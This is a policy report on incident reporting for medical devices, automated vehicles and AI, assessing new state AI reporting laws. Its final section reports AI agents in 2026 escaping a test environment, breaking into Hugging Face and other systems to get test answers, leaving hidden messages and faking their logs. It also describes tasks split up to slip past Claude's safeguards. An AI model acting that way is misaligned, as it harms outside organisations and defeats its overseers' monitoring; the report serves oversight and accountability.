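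However, the 30-day deadline starts only when someone at the hospital first documents the incident. Corinne Hohl, a doctor whose commentary RAPS (2015) summarised, objected that the law does not require anyone to document a serious drug reaction. The same gap exists for devices, so a hospital with poor records can comply with the law while sending Health Canada very few reports.

### What Canadian hospitals have reported

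Health Canada expected the country's roughly 775 hospitals to send at least 12,140 device reports a year. That was the average number manufacturers and importers had been filing, and officials assumed most of those incidents had happened in a hospital or sent a patient to one. They based their forecast for drugs mainly on the under-reporting rate that Hazell and Shakir had found for serious reactions in hospitals.

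Both forecasts were far too high. Health Canada's *Mandatory Reporting by Hospitals* (2022), a set of webinar slides, gives totals of 4,408 device reports and 11,216 drug reports up to the end of April 2022. As yearly averages, these compare with the forecasts as follows:

| | Forecast per year | Received per year | Share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device incidents | 12,140 | About 1,800 | 15% |
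| Serious drug reactions | 85,658 | About 4,600 | 5% |

The pandemic contributed heavily to even the 15%. Hospitals sent almost 3,500 of the device reports in 2020, according to Health Canada's *Medical Devices Action Plan*. The department's online dashboard, *Serious adverse drug reactions and medical device incidents reported by Canadian hospitals*, attributes spikes in April and May 2020 to reports about masks and other protective equipment. Without the 2020 reports, about 900 remain for the other 16 months, roughly 5% of the forecast rate. Health Canada's *Health product highlights 2021* appears to credit the new duty with almost 1,200 device reports in 2021 alone. That figure is inconsistent with the webinar total, but it would still be only 10% of the forecast.

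These percentages do not measure completeness, because the forecast was a planning figure, not a count of reportable events. Manufacturers also report failures that happen at home and never reach a hospital, which would make the forecast too high, but they miss many incidents as well. Hospitals also had more urgent work than reporting incidents in 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic. Volume stayed low afterwards in at least one Canadian health region. Southern Health's *Annual Analysis 2023/24* (2024) shows that the region sent 34 drug reports and one device report in a year.

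Hospitals also added little to the total number of device reports Health Canada receives. Health Canada's *Annual trends for the adverse reaction case reports of health products* (2018) shows that the total had already grown from 4,008 in 2008 to 11,307 in 2017, before hospitals had any duty to report. In 2021 the total was 39,601, and 1,200 hospital reports would be 3% of that.

The dashboard breaks down reports by province, not by hospital, so it does not show what share of the 775 hospitals had reported anything. According to the webinar slides, hospitals with at least 100 beds had sent 89% of the device reports for which Health Canada knew the hospital's size. Large hospitals would be expected to send most of the reports, since they treat more patients and use more complicated equipment. But hospitals with 30 beds or fewer sent only 104 device reports in over two years, which suggests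 that many had sent none.

Hospitals also often reported late. Of the two types of report, drug and device, they met the 30-day deadline for 81% of one and 67% of the other. Southern Health's on-time rate fell from 93% to 83% in its latest year.

The effect on drug reports is clearer. Hospitals' share of all drug reaction reports rose from 1.3% to 9%, according to figures from Health Canada's *Evaluation of the Pharmaceutical Drugs Program* (2024) quoted by Western Standard. However, this share doesn't measure how many reactions went unreported.

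Someone has to search patient records to find events that went unreported. *Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals* examined the records of 500 patients, chosen at random from 2018 to 2021, at a heart and lung hospital in Quebec. The researchers found 302 serious adverse events linked to drugs, and no sign that the hospital had reported any of them to Health Canada. About 160 of the events dated from 2020 and 2021, after the law began requiring the hospital to report.

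One specialist hospital cannot represent all 775 hospitals. The researchers also counted an event as reported only if they found a form or note saying so, and they may have classed as drug reactions some events that the treating doctors had put down to illness. Still, the law evidently had little effect at this hospital. If it had reported even one serious event in ten, the researchers should have found around 16 reports from those two years.

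Health Canada may not have been ready for more reports. Its *Joint Audit and Evaluation of the Medical Devices Program 2013-14 to 2019-20* found delays in processing device reports and assessing incidents. About 7% of the programme's 2018–19 budget went to monitoring devices already on sale, and the number of staff doing that work had fallen. The auditors warned that the hospital duty might double the number of device reports, and that inspectors would have to look for hospitals that were not reporting. The department had not fully worked out what this would require.

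The cost to hospitals was also a concern. Those consulted said a report took about four hours of staff time, and the Canada Gazette put the cost of each device report at nearly $600 Canadian, including administration. The pre-filled drug reports in the Boston pilot took under a minute. Canada held over 250 outreach events to explain the duty, but outreach does not reduce the time needed to complete a report.

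### Australia's duty is too new to judge

Australia has introduced a similar duty more gradually. Parliament amended the law in March 2023 to cover public, private and day hospitals. The duty was due to start on 21 March 2025, according to the law firm Maddocks, but reporting was instead voluntary for a year from that month, giving hospitals time to build up their reporting systems. It became mandatory on 21 March 2026, according to the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), Australia's device regulator.

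The first stage is narrower than the Canadian duty. It covers deaths and serious deterioration in a patient's health associated with high-risk devices (Williams, McKie and Cass, 2026, *New mandatory medical device reporting*). General practices and residential aged care homes have no duty to report. The law makes each hospital's chief executive, or the equivalent, responsible for reporting, so the TGA has a named person to pursue.

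The Australian duty has been in force for less than nine months, which is too short to show whether it works. The voluntary year before it could eventually serve as a baseline. If hospitals send many more reports after March 2026 than in that year, the legal obligation probably contributed, although the TGA's publicity and the hospitals' growing experience would have too.

### Sentinel hospitals

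Health Canada considered limiting its reporting duty to teaching hospitals or large community hospitals, but decided this would miss incidents treated elsewhere. The US Congress had chosen the narrower approach in 1997, when it passed a law to replace universal hospital reporting with reports from a representative "subset of user facilities", according to an FDA notice about the resulting network, MedSun. The FDA built the network but kept universal reporting as well.

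The FDA launched MedSun in 2002. MDDI (2005), a trade magazine, reported an initial goal of 500 hospitals, but FDA's *MedSun Newsletter* (2022) describes only about 300 members, including nursing homes and home health providers. Medtech Insight's *FDA MedSun Focus Shifts From Recruitment To Educational Outreach* (2005) reported that the agency had decided to seek more and better reports from existing members instead of recruiting new ones. This suggests that recruiting and training a hospital had not been enough to keep good reports coming.

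Members of the network get a response to their reports, which ordinary hospitals rarely do. According to FDA's *MedSun*, researchers contact the facility to clarify each problem, then share what they learn with other clinicians without naming the facility or the patient. The FDA also encourages members to report close calls, which the law does not require. These practices should help with two of clinicians' main complaints, lack of feedback and doubt about what to report.

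It is much harder to tell how many more reports this produces. Hospitals and other facilities file only about 0.5% of the reports in MAUDE, compared with 3.3% to 8.6% in Israel's system, according to *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024*. The American figure includes MedSun's reports, so the network has not made hospitals a major source of reports. However, the figure leaves out injuries that hospitals report to manufacturers. NCHR, a nonprofit health research centre in Washington, supported continuing MedSun but told the FDA that too few reports came in to reveal patterns of device failure. The FDA has not updated MedSun's search page since July 2024, so outsiders can no longer easily check recent years, although the reports still go into MAUDE.

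Canada's smaller sentinel network can be roughly compared with the general duty to report. Between 2009 and 2017, the network sent Health Canada 1,476 device reports, or 164 a year, while its membership grew from 10 health authorities to 16. Under the general duty, all 775 hospitals together have since sent between 650 and 1,200 a year, excluding the surge of 2020. That is four to seven times as many, but from a far larger group. A typical sentinel authority sent ten or more reports a year, while the average hospital under the duty sent one or two. The difference per hospital is smaller, because one authority can run several hospitals.

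A sentinel network could show how incomplete reporting is at other hospitals, though it cannot make reporting complete across a country. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sentinel hospitals report 20 device incidents per 10,000 admissions and other hospitals report 2. If their patients and devices are similar, the other hospitals are failing to report at least 90% of incidents, and more if the sentinel hospitals miss some too. But hospitals that volunteer as sentinels may treat sicker patients or use newer devices, which would raise their true incident rate and make reporting at the other hospitals look worse than it is.

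### How a registry found a failing hip

Hospitals send the Australian Orthopaedic Association National Joint Replacement Registry a record of each hip or knee replacement, including the product used, whether or not anyone suspects a problem with the device. If a surgeon later has to replace or remove part of the joint (a revision), the registry links that operation to the first one. It can then calculate how often each product fails and compare that rate with those of competing products.

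This is how it identified the ASR, a metal-on-metal hip made by DePuy, a division of Johnson & Johnson. DePuy sold one version for resurfacing, in which the surgeon caps the top of the thigh bone instead of removing it, and another, the ASR XL, for conventional hip replacement. The main dates come from *What is happening with hip replacement?*, an article in the Medical Journal of Australia, and a Parliament of Australia inquiry:

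| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 and 2004 | The resurfacing version, then the conventional one, goes on sale in Australia |
| 2006 | The registry's annual report raises concerns about the resurfacing version |
| 2007 | The registry identifies the resurfacing version as an outlier |
| 2008 | The registry identifies both versions as outliers |
| December 2009 | Johnson & Johnson withdraws both from the Australian market |
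| August 2010 | DePuy recalls both worldwide after seeing new data from the British registry |

To count as an outlier, the resurfacing version needed a revision rate more than twice that of all other resurfacing products combined, and the difference had to be too large to be due to chance. De Steiger and colleagues later published the rates for the conventional version in The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery. Dangerousdrugs.us (2013) quotes the paper as reporting that surgeons had used this version in 4,406 recorded operations by the end of 2009, and that 9.3% of patients needed a revision within five years, compared with 3.4% for other conventional hips.

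Many of those patients had received their hips less than five years earlier. The researchers accounted for this with the Kaplan-Meier method, which counts each patient only for as long as the registry has followed them. A patient who had the operation two years ago contributes only to the failure rate for the first two years. Without this adjustment, a new product would look safer than an old one because its patients had less time to need a revision.

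The registry for England and Wales found an even larger difference. *Recall of medical devices*, a notice from Singapore's regulator, HSA, reports that 2.9% of 216,693 patients needed a revision within five years, compared with 12% of those with the ASR resurfacing version and 13% of those with the conventional one. The same error is unlikely to have occurred in two registries on opposite sides of the world.

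Incident reports could not have produced these comparisons, no matter how conscientiously surgeons filed them. Suppose surgeons implanted 1,000 of one hip and 10,000 of another, and a regulator received 93 reports of revisions for the first and 340 for the second. The first hip would have the higher revision rate, 9.3% against 3.4%, but the regulator would see only that the second had more reports. The counts here are invented to match the Australian rates. A registry can calculate such rates because it records successful operations too, which gives it the total number of operations that MAUDE lacks.

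Registries also avoid the judgment calls that cause so many reports to go missing. A surgeon doing a revision records the operation as always, without having to decide whether the implant was defective, whether the law covers the case or whether the patient was just unlucky. The pattern emerges when the registry adds up the cases. A registry that collected every patient's later diagnosis could have revealed the morcellator cancers in the same way.

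But a registry captures only the events it is designed to record. It does not count a painful hip as a failure if the patient never has another operation, and it misses faulty parts that surgeons notice and discard before implanting them. Registries are also slow to detect failures that take years to appear. In England and Wales, 1.0% of all hip patients had a revision within one year and 2.9% within five, so most revisions in those five years came after the first year.

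Detecting a problem does not guarantee that anyone will act on it either. The registry identified the ASR hip as an outlier in 2007, but the hip stayed on the market for more than two years afterwards, and many patients received it in that time. BioSpace's *Australian Regulators Criticized for Waiting Three Years to Recall DePuy* repeated a newspaper's claim that surgeons implanted about 5,000 of the hips after the TGA first had solid evidence. That figure looks too high, because the registry recorded only 5,573 ASR operations of both kinds from 2003 to the end of 2009.

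### Estimating completeness from two sources

Most devices have no registry, but a regulator can still estimate how many events it is missing by comparing its reports with a second list compiled independently, for example by searching hospital records. This method is called capture-recapture, and ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

The following numbers are invented. A regulator holds 40 reports about a device. Researchers search patient records and find 60 events, 12 of which match reports the regulator already has. The regulator therefore knew about 12 of the 60, or 20%. If the 60 are a fair sample of all events, the regulator's 40 reports should also be about 20% of the total, which gives 200 events. The Chapman estimate adjusts this slightly, because the simple version tends to come out too high when the numbers are small:

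total events = (40 + 1) × (60 + 1) ÷ (12 + 1) − 1 ≈ 191

completeness = 40 ÷ 191 ≈ 21%

The two lists contain 88 different events (40 + 60 − 12), so about 103 events appear in neither. The estimate is imprecise because the lists overlap so little. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 117 to 265 total events, so completeness could be anywhere from 15% to 34%.

That interval allows only for chance. The method also assumes that the two sources are independent, so that being on one list doesn't change an event's chance of being on the other. This is often untrue. A death is more likely than a minor injury both to reach the regulator and to leave a clear trace in the patient's file. The lists then overlap more than independent lists would, and reporting looks more complete than it is. If the overlap in the example were 24 instead of 12, the estimate would fall to 99 events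 and completeness would appear to be 40%. If staff who record an incident in one system tend not to record it in the other, reporting looks less complete than it is.

Matching has to be accurate too. Reports often lack the date or place, so researchers may not recognise that two records describe the same event. If they missed 4 of the 12 matches, the estimate would rise to 277 events and completeness would appear to be 14%. Wrongly matching records of two separate events would lower the estimate and make reporting appear more complete.

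Finally, both lists must cover the same hospitals and dates and use the same definition of a reportable event. If 20 of the 60 events from the record search did not meet the legal definition, and none of those 20 were among the 12 matches, removing them would cut the estimate to 128 events and raise completeness to 31%. A company accused of underreporting would have good reason to check first whether the events met the definition.

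Canada is a promising place to try the method because hospitals and manufacturers both report device incidents directly to Health Canada, which could match the two sets of reports. In April 2022, Health Canada began notifying manufacturers whenever a hospital reported one of their devices, though it had put this practice on hold by that June. The analysis would have to allow for these notices, since they could prompt manufacturers to file reports they would not otherwise have made. Manufacturers also hear about many incidents directly from hospitals. Both problems would increase the overlap between the two sets of reports, so the true completeness of reporting would probably be lower than the estimate.

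## Which device reporting failures to expect from AI developers

Evidence from medical device reporting supports seven predictions about how AI developers will report incidents under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Each prediction needs an observation that would count against it, because otherwise it could not be tested.

### Seven predictions

Developers will fail to recognise some reportable events. Physicians did not treat cancer spread by a morcellator as a device problem because the device had worked as intended, and a model that gives dangerous help in ordinary, fluent prose also seems to be working. Developers are especially likely to miss events covered by the deception clause in the state laws. The clause applies when a model gets round its developer's monitoring, and a model that does this well is less likely to be noticed.

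Staff will notice other events but decide that they fall below the legal threshold. "Materially" higher catastrophic risk has no numerical definition, and the developer makes the first judgement, as Philips did about its foam. Companies in other industries have exploited similar latitude. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews nine American industries and cites a study of state data breach laws. Some of these laws exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about breaches.

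Developers will also tend to date their discovery of an incident late. Suppose monitoring software flags an event on Monday, an engineer looks at it on Thursday, and lawyers conclude three weeks later that it qualifies as a reportable incident. In California the developer could date its discovery from the lawyers' conclusion. The New York and Illinois laws leave less room for this, but a company can still be slow to look at an alert.

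The reports will be thin because the state laws require so little. The laws do not specify what investigation must follow an incident or what evidence the developer must keep (LaRoche, 2026, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*). Wei and Heim note that companies that expect lawsuits may also deliberately document less.

A few companies will file most of the reports, but they may not be the least safe, because a developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that does not. Some concentration is inevitable with so few developers, so the useful comparison is between each company's share of reports and its share of AI use.

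Many reports will have no visible effect, as happened for years with the FDA's stapler summaries. California's Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack.

Finally, reports will surge after publicity, as they did after the Philips recall. This is the least certain of the seven predictions. Patients and their lawyers can prompt a device maker to report thousands of old injuries, but AI users may not know that California accepts reports or be able to tell which model harmed them.

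| Expected failure | What would count against it | Who could check in California |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised events | An outside team searches a sample of logs and finds no reportable incident that staff had missed | Someone the developer lets in |
| Events wrongly judged below the threshold | Independent reviewers agree with nearly all decisions not to report | Someone the developer lets in |
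| Late discovery dates | Discovery dates fall within a day or two of the first internal alert | An investigator with access to internal messages |
| Thin reports | Most reports, or later amendments, identify a cause | Office of Emergency Services |
| Concentration in a few companies | Each developer's share of reports roughly matches its share of use | Office of Emergency Services, if it has usage figures |
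| Reports with no effect | The state issues warnings or changes rules because of particular reports | Anyone, if the state explains its reasons |
| Surges after publicity | Monthly counts stay level after a widely covered incident | Office of Emergency Services |

Outsiders could check only one of these themselves. An anonymised yearly total cannot show a two-month surge or which company filed the reports. Critical safety incidents may also be so rare that the state receives only a handful of reports, too few for anyone to say much about concentration or surges.

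### Where AI developers differ from device makers

Some differences between the two industries should make AI reporting better than device reporting. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, whereas thousands file device reports, so an agency could know each AI developer well and would need few inspectors to check them all.

Developers can also automatically log what their models do, such as each command an AI agent runs and when it runs it. Developers that keep and search these logs could therefore report a much larger share of incidents than device makers do. Developers lose this advantage when they publish a model's weights, because other people can then run the model on their own computers.

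Other differences should make reporting worse. Hospitals have reported device injuries poorly, but they keep their own records, which let researchers and inspectors find events missing from the FDA's database. An AI developer often holds the only full record of what its model did. Businesses that build products on the model may hear of harm first, but the state laws don't require them to report it. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency.

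The agencies that receive AI reports also have few ways to check them. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California's law has no systematic means of verification, so enforcement must depend on news stories, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Relying on whistleblowers can work, since they exposed the Ancure graft failures. But late amendments to the California law narrowed which employees it protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

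Incidents during internal testing are another problem. A pump cannot injure patients before it is used on them, but an AI agent with internet access can do damage before its release, when only the developer's employees are watching. California's rules partly cover this. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. However, these risk assessments are a poor substitute for records of actual incidents.

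AI can also do harm without an obvious victim. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticised the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes one event. They gave the example of pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another and pushed prices up without any agreement between the sellers. Each driver paid a little more, and nobody had an injury to report. Even if someone had reported the price rise, it probably would not count as a serious incident under the EU AI Act. Their other examples include a cyberattack in which the attackers split their work into innocent-looking tasks for Anthropic's model Claude, so that no single task would have appeared to be an incident.

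### Crash reports from automated vehicles

Automated vehicles are a useful middle case because they have both machine logs and a five-year-old reporting duty. In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. The order covers cars that drive themselves and cars with "Level 2" driver assistance, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises.

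NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has a much clearer trigger than the AI laws. It requires a report on a car with Level 2 driver assistance if the system was in use within 30 seconds of a crash and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag or involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. For self-driving cars, certain property damage is also enough. The company does not have to decide whether the software was to blame, and it must report even if it has not verified the information or disagrees with it. This removes most of the judgement calls that kept device events out of the FDA's database.

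The deadline still runs from when the company receives notice of the crash. NHTSA extended it from one day to five for the most serious crashes in June 2025.

Tesla had filed almost 90% of reports on driver-assistance crashes by August 2025 (2,308 of just over 2,600), according to heise online's *US authority investigates*. Tesla also has the most cars with driver assistance on American roads. But NHTSA warns that a company whose cars transmit data automatically may report more crashes simply because it hears about more of them, while others depend on owners getting in touch. Companies do not have to say how many vehicles they have or how far these travel, so the public cannot calculate crash rates. They can also ask NHTSA to withhold the written account of a crash as confidential business information.

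#### Cruise: a report that left out the worst part

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise filed a report the next day and another on 11 October. Neither mentioned the dragging, although the form asks for a description of what happened after the crash. Cruise first included it in an update on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. Cruise had, however, given NHTSA the full video on 3 October, before filing the first report. Employees had also tried to show the video in a call that morning, but the part with the dragging did not play, and their spoken summary did not mention the dragging, according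 to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

Cruise agreed in September 2024 to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. That November it admitted providing a false record with intent to influence a federal investigation, and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that defers prosecution for three years. California's utilities commission had also fined it $112,500 (SFist, 2024). These penalties totalled about $2.1 million. Cruise also lost its state licence to carry passengers without a driver (Fortune, 2024), which probably hurt the company far more.

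Cruise's two early reports met their deadlines, so they would have counted as successes in a study of timeliness like Everhart's. The car's cameras had recorded everything, but a person still wrote the report. NHTSA could compare the written account with the video, whereas California's AI law does not require developers to attach their logs. When Cruise reviewed its earlier reports, it found four others that lacked necessary details, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. The consent order also required Cruise to report the miles its cars drove in each zip code, which NHTSA's general order does not require.

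#### Tesla: reports that arrived months late

NHTSA (2025) opened an inquiry in August 2025 after finding that Tesla had submitted numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes. Most were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla had sent many of them in a single batch, as some device makers did. It blamed the delays on a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

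In September NHTSA sent Tesla a list of about 120 reports with possible delays. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) demanded the date Tesla first had notice of each crash and the date an employee first heard of it. For some of the reports, Tesla had listed its source as an "Internal Data Process Review", which resembles Becton Dickinson's explanation for its late device reports. NHTSA had also received information that Tesla might not have reported some crashes that customers had described in complaints or warranty claims.

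The agency does not appear to have announced an outcome, so Tesla may still show that it reported promptly once it had notice. If a car sends crash data to a company's server and no employee looks at it for months, the company may say that it had no notice until someone looked. AI developers could make the same argument about their logs. A law could rule out this argument by counting the deadline from when the company's systems receive the data, though developers would then need software that reliably identifies reportable events.

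NHTSA can impose larger penalties than most agencies that will receive AI reports. Its maximum is $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series, compared with $1 million for a first violation under the state AI laws. Companies still filed late and incomplete reports. In 2026 the agency sought approval to keep collecting crash reports for three more years, and Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory reporting essential to the agency's oversight.

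### Proposals for AI reporting

Wei and Heim argue that a reporting system's design should follow from its purpose, and they set out seven choices that its designers have to make. California's law fits their scheme roughly as follows:

| Choice | Options | California |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or holding companies accountable | Both |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, third parties, governments | Developers must and the public may, to the Office of Emergency Services |
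| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety, and security where tampering with or theft of a model leads to death or injury |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazards, exposure to a hazard, near misses, harm | Mostly harm |
| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory for developers, with fines only for large ones |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
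| What follows a report | Sharing, publication, audit, regulatory action | Official review and a yearly anonymised summary |

Wei and Heim warn that a single system seldom serves both learning and accountability, because people volunteer less information when they expect punishment. American aviation separates the two. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs a confidential reporting programme that has received more than two million reports since 1975. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined a similar NASA programme. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would cooperate as much as airlines, since they compete fiercely, guard technical details and have almost no unions to help run such a scheme.

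An encouraging example comes from aviation. An estimated 91% of collisions between animals and commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator, far more than any estimate for medical devices. At least ten other systems supplement the main one, so the regulator may still learn of a collision that the pilot doesn't report. But bird strikes are obvious and usually nobody's fault, which makes them very different from AI errors.

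*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also centres on having several reporting routes. Dixon and Frase propose mandatory reporting for specified incidents, voluntary reporting for organisations and professionals outside the mandate, and a simple channel for the public and journalists, all using one standard format. They also want an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, and suggest collecting technical data automatically.

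The evidence from medical devices supports automatic data collection and investigators with access to original records better than it supports extra reporting channels. Clinicians have long been able to report voluntarily to the FDA, but few do. An investigator with access to original records could deal with reports that are late or lack detail, as well as those that are missing. Automatic collection would help for the same reason, provided the company did not choose which data to send.

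*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report published in November by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, advises California on putting its law into practice. It says the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and decide how to triage it. It describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while empowering government to verify their claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes the law less generously, and its view is more accurate for incident reports, because the reporting section gives the state no right of inspection.

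California may soon go further. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on expanded incident reporting, mandatory independent verification and auditors embedded in AI companies. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight on 18 November. Embedded auditors could test several of the seven predictions, because they might see events that a developer decides not to report.

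### The case against broad duties

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that sweeping requirements would burden developers, produce information of little use and expose companies to lawsuits. He would prefer a narrower focus on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025).

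The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, would also limit mandatory reporting to grave events, such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction. Reporting near misses and operational failures would be voluntary. The experience of clinicians and railway companies suggests that a voluntary channel might not bring in enough of these reports.

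Requiring reports of near misses would create more work. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from health care that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If AI had the same ratio, ten harmful incidents a year would come with 3,000 near misses. If each report took four hours, as Canadian hospitals said theirs did, reporting them would occupy six or seven full-time staff. Developers with over $500 million in revenue could easily afford that between them, but the same duty would be a much greater burden on the many small businesses that use their models.

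Noise is a more serious concern, because the regulator's staff have to read the reports. Grouping similar events into published summaries, as the FDA now allows for device malfunctions, would give them less to read. Duplication is also avoidable. Wei and Heim cite American cybersecurity as a warning, where 22 federal agencies run at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap.

Jeanmarie replies that reporting reduces a company's risk in lawsuits, because a record of learning from incidents is evidence that it acted reasonably. That should help a company that fixed the problem, but one that reported an incident and changed nothing would have created a dated record of what it knew, which plaintiffs could use against it. Wei and Heim suggest that lawmakers settle in advance whether litigants can obtain incident reports. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be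 more likely to report if the law protected reports from disclosure in court. Such protection would have to exclude the underlying logs, or companies could use a report to keep that evidence out of court.

Sean McGregor launched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incidents drawn mostly from news coverage. He argues that careful companies would benefit from better statistics, because without them people blame the whole industry for harm caused by its least responsible member. He points to aviation, where the government knows how safe flying is per mile. Calculating that rate requires a count of miles as well as accidents, but California's incident reports don't have to include a comparable count, such as the number of tasks a company's AI agents carried out.

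## AI agent incidents of 2026 tested against the reporting laws

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have since acknowledged other cases in which their agents entered outside systems without permission. These incidents were the first public test of the new reporting laws. California's emergency office concluded that the Hugging Face breach fell outside the state's law, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's rules covered it.

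Four of the incidents have the fullest reporting history:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Whom it told | Legal duty to report | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | July | Days later, from Hugging Face, by OpenAI's account | The public on 21 July; also the EU's AI Office | Doubtful in California; disputed in the EU | California: "did not meet the threshold"; the AI Office asked for more information |
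| OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki | Spring, for about two months | Weeks before it said anything publicly | The public on 5 September; accounts differ on whether it filed an EU report | Unclear | European Commission investigating |
| OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry | May | By mid-September at the latest | The public in September; no formal EU report by 18 September | Unclear | AI Office in contact with OpenAI |
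| An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations | Summer | By early September at the latest | The public | Unclear | AI Office asked for more information |

### Hugging Face: who knew, and when

The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that they attacked Hugging Face because they reasoned it might hold the answers to the test they were taking. About 700 agents carried out some 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets and affected nothing else that its customers use.

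Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack before OpenAI, the developer, did. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own.

OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days afterwards. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, repeats this account but also alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, according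 to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. It may have known about something worth reporting before the July attack, since the wiki and RubyGems incidents both date from that spring.

A company cannot report what it does not monitor. Küsters adds in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that a record is of little use unless it alerts someone. A person who reads one agent's written reasoning may well spot a problem, but it is much harder to alert staff to the few bad cases among millions.

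The records may also be false. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. Automatic logs are supposed to be one of AI developers' main advantages over device makers. This problem has no real counterpart in the device record, because a broken infusion pump does not alter its service history.

The day on which OpenAI found out matters because every legal deadline would run from it. Suppose it was 16 July, and suppose that each law had applied:

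- New York's and Illinois's 72-hour limit, which starts in January 2027, would have made a report due by 19 July.
- The five days that the EU's voluntary code allows for a serious cybersecurity breach would have ended on 21 July.
- California's fifteen days would have ended on 31 July.

If OpenAI had reported to regulators on the day it told the public, it would have met the European and Californian deadlines and missed the 72-hour limit by two days. If it had found out about the incident one day earlier and still reported on that date, it would have missed the European deadline too.

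### Why California's law did not clearly apply

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident and found that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Nobody had been hurt, which left only the deception clause. They took its three conditions in turn:

- The model must use deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this possible, since the agents had bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But the agents might simply have used every means available, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
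- The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it. This was arguably true. OpenAI was testing the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks in a closed environment, and as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it had not planned for an attack on a real company.
- The event must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet, because the breach did little financial damage and was a long way from the catastrophes that the law describes.

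The state reached the same conclusion. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

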